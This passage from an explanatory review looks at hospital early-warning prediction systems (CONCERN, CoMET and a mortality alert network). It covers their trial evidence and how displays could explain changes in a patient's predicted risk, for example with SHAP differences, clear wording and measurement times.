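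| CONCERN | Every hour | A change of colour | Prediction details after a double-click |

In Na and colleagues' system, used by more than 200 staff in seven hospitals, a red alert appears if a patient's risk of dying reaches 20% or has risen by 10 percentage points since the previous day. Doctors found the second condition useful for young patients whose low risk had suddenly risen, whereas they already expected an 80-year-old to be at high risk. At the main hospital, the two conditions together identified 70.5% of the patients who went on to die or enter hospice care, and 47.7% of the red alerts were for these patients.

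Clicking on a prediction opens a SHAP chart, but this chart doesn't explain the change that triggered the alert. One patient's mortality risk rose from 1.9% to 23.8% between 23 and 24 March 2023. The chart for 24 March shows why the risk was above the average prediction of 7%. Its largest contributions include 6 points from age and 5 from a high fall-risk score. The patient's age was practically the same the day before, so it doesn't help explain the overnight rise. Agitation, which contributed 2 points, and several new requests for specialist consultations seem more relevant, although the requests may reflect the staff's own concern.

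The network could explain the change without running its models again. It already calculates SHAP values for every patient each day, and subtracting one day's values from the next day's, as Wang did for wind turbines, would show which contributions had grown.

*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* (Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of CoMET in a 24-bed children's ICU in Virginia. Large screens show each patient as a comet on a chart, with cardiovascular risk on one axis and respiratory risk on the other. The comet's tail traces the risk over the past three hours. A score of 1 is the average risk for the unit. A clinician must examine the patient if a score rises by 2 within three hours or exceeds 4. The display shows at a glance whether a risk is rising or falling, but not which measurements account for the change.

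Cardiac arrests fell from 3.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 patient days after the unit introduced the display, which could easily be due to chance. Arrests in which staff could not restore the child's circulation fell from 1.4 to 0.4 per 1,000 patient days, or from about 12 to 4 events. The second drop was statistically significant, but the study compared the 18 months before the display with the 18 months after, without adjusting for differences in age or illness. Spaeder and colleagues could not measure how often staff followed the protocol.

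*The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, written by researchers who develop such systems, recommends displaying changing risks instead of sounding alarms. The researchers cite their earlier work on sepsis in newborns, where monitoring heart-rate patterns improved outcomes in a large randomised trial. That trial supports monitoring the risk, but it did not test explanations of why the risk had changed.

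*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for one of the three systems. CONCERN shows a patient's risk of deterioration as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list. The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. Mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely, perhaps because staff recognised deterioration sooner.

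This is an impressive result, since early warning scores often fail to improve outcomes in practice, as *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* notes. But all CONCERN units had both the icon and the details, so the trial can't show whether the explanation contributed. The icon also gives limited information about changes, because it stays yellow all day if a patient's risk climbs steadily within the yellow range.

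CONCERN deliberately uses the kind of signal that makes a lactate order misleading. The model looks at how often and when nurses assess a patient, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains. Nurses check more often when something worries them, and the system passes this concern on to the rest of the team. The information is useful as long as staff know where it comes from. But if a nurse checks a patient more often because the icon has turned yellow, the extra checks could raise the next score even though the patient has not got worse.

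No trial appears to have compared explanations of a change in risk with explanations of the current risk. The surveys tested explanations of the current risk, and the trials compared a whole system with usual care. A direct test could randomly assign each alert from the same model to show one of the two explanations, with the same number of items on screen. It would need to include false alarms and record how quickly staff responded and what they did.

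### What a display needs

The studies and the running example suggest some requirements for such a display, but nobody has tested them together. In the example, the risk rises from 12% to 73% at hour 2. DeltaSHAP's contributions, plus a line for earlier data, would give the following list.

| Reason for the rise of 61 points | Effect on risk | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure dropped | +45 points | Hour 2 |
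| Heart rate rose | +10 points | Hour 2 |
| Earlier readings still taking effect | +6 points | Hour 1 |

The list shows the direction of each effect in words as well as signs, because a sign alone is ambiguous. At hour 3, DeltaSHAP assigns −34 points to blood pressure. A nurse who sees "blood pressure −34" could think the pressure has fallen, when it has recovered and lowered the risk. The wording "Blood pressure recovered: risk down 34 points" avoids this. The units also need explaining. In Brown and colleagues' survey, an attribution of 4.5 meant 4.5 standard deviations above the average contribution, which few people would guess.

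In the same survey, 30 of 39 participants preferred a list of the few most important features to a complete list. A short list should still combine the remaining contributions into a single entry, because staff would otherwise expect the listed features to account for the whole change. Large contributions can cancel out within that entry, so staff should be able to expand it and see them separately.

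Each item also needs the time of its measurement, so that staff do not mistake a forward-filled value for a new result. The time of the prediction also matters, because a patient may improve or deteriorate before staff see the prediction. The Connecticut system extracts its data at midnight, but its predictions reach staff at about eight in the morning.

Small changes in risk may be noise, and explaining them would waste clinicians' attention. If the heart-rate score at hour 2 could be off by 0.2 in either direction, the predicted risk would vary by about 4 points, so a 3-point change would not be worth explaining. A developer could set a threshold for which changes to explain by checking how much the risk fluctuates in stable patients. An estimate from the *Delta-XAI* experiments is that about 0.7% of hourly changes are at least 10 points. At that rate, a 10-point threshold would produce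 roughly three explanations a day on a 20-bed ward.

An hourly threshold would miss a slow deterioration, though. A patient's risk could rise by 3 points an hour, or 24 points over an eight-hour shift, without triggering an explanation. The display should therefore also compare the current risk with the risk when a clinician last reviewed the patient, as Hardt and colleagues' alerts did. This requires explaining changes over several hours, but SWING's advantage in finding the most influential values largely disappeared in tests with such gaps.
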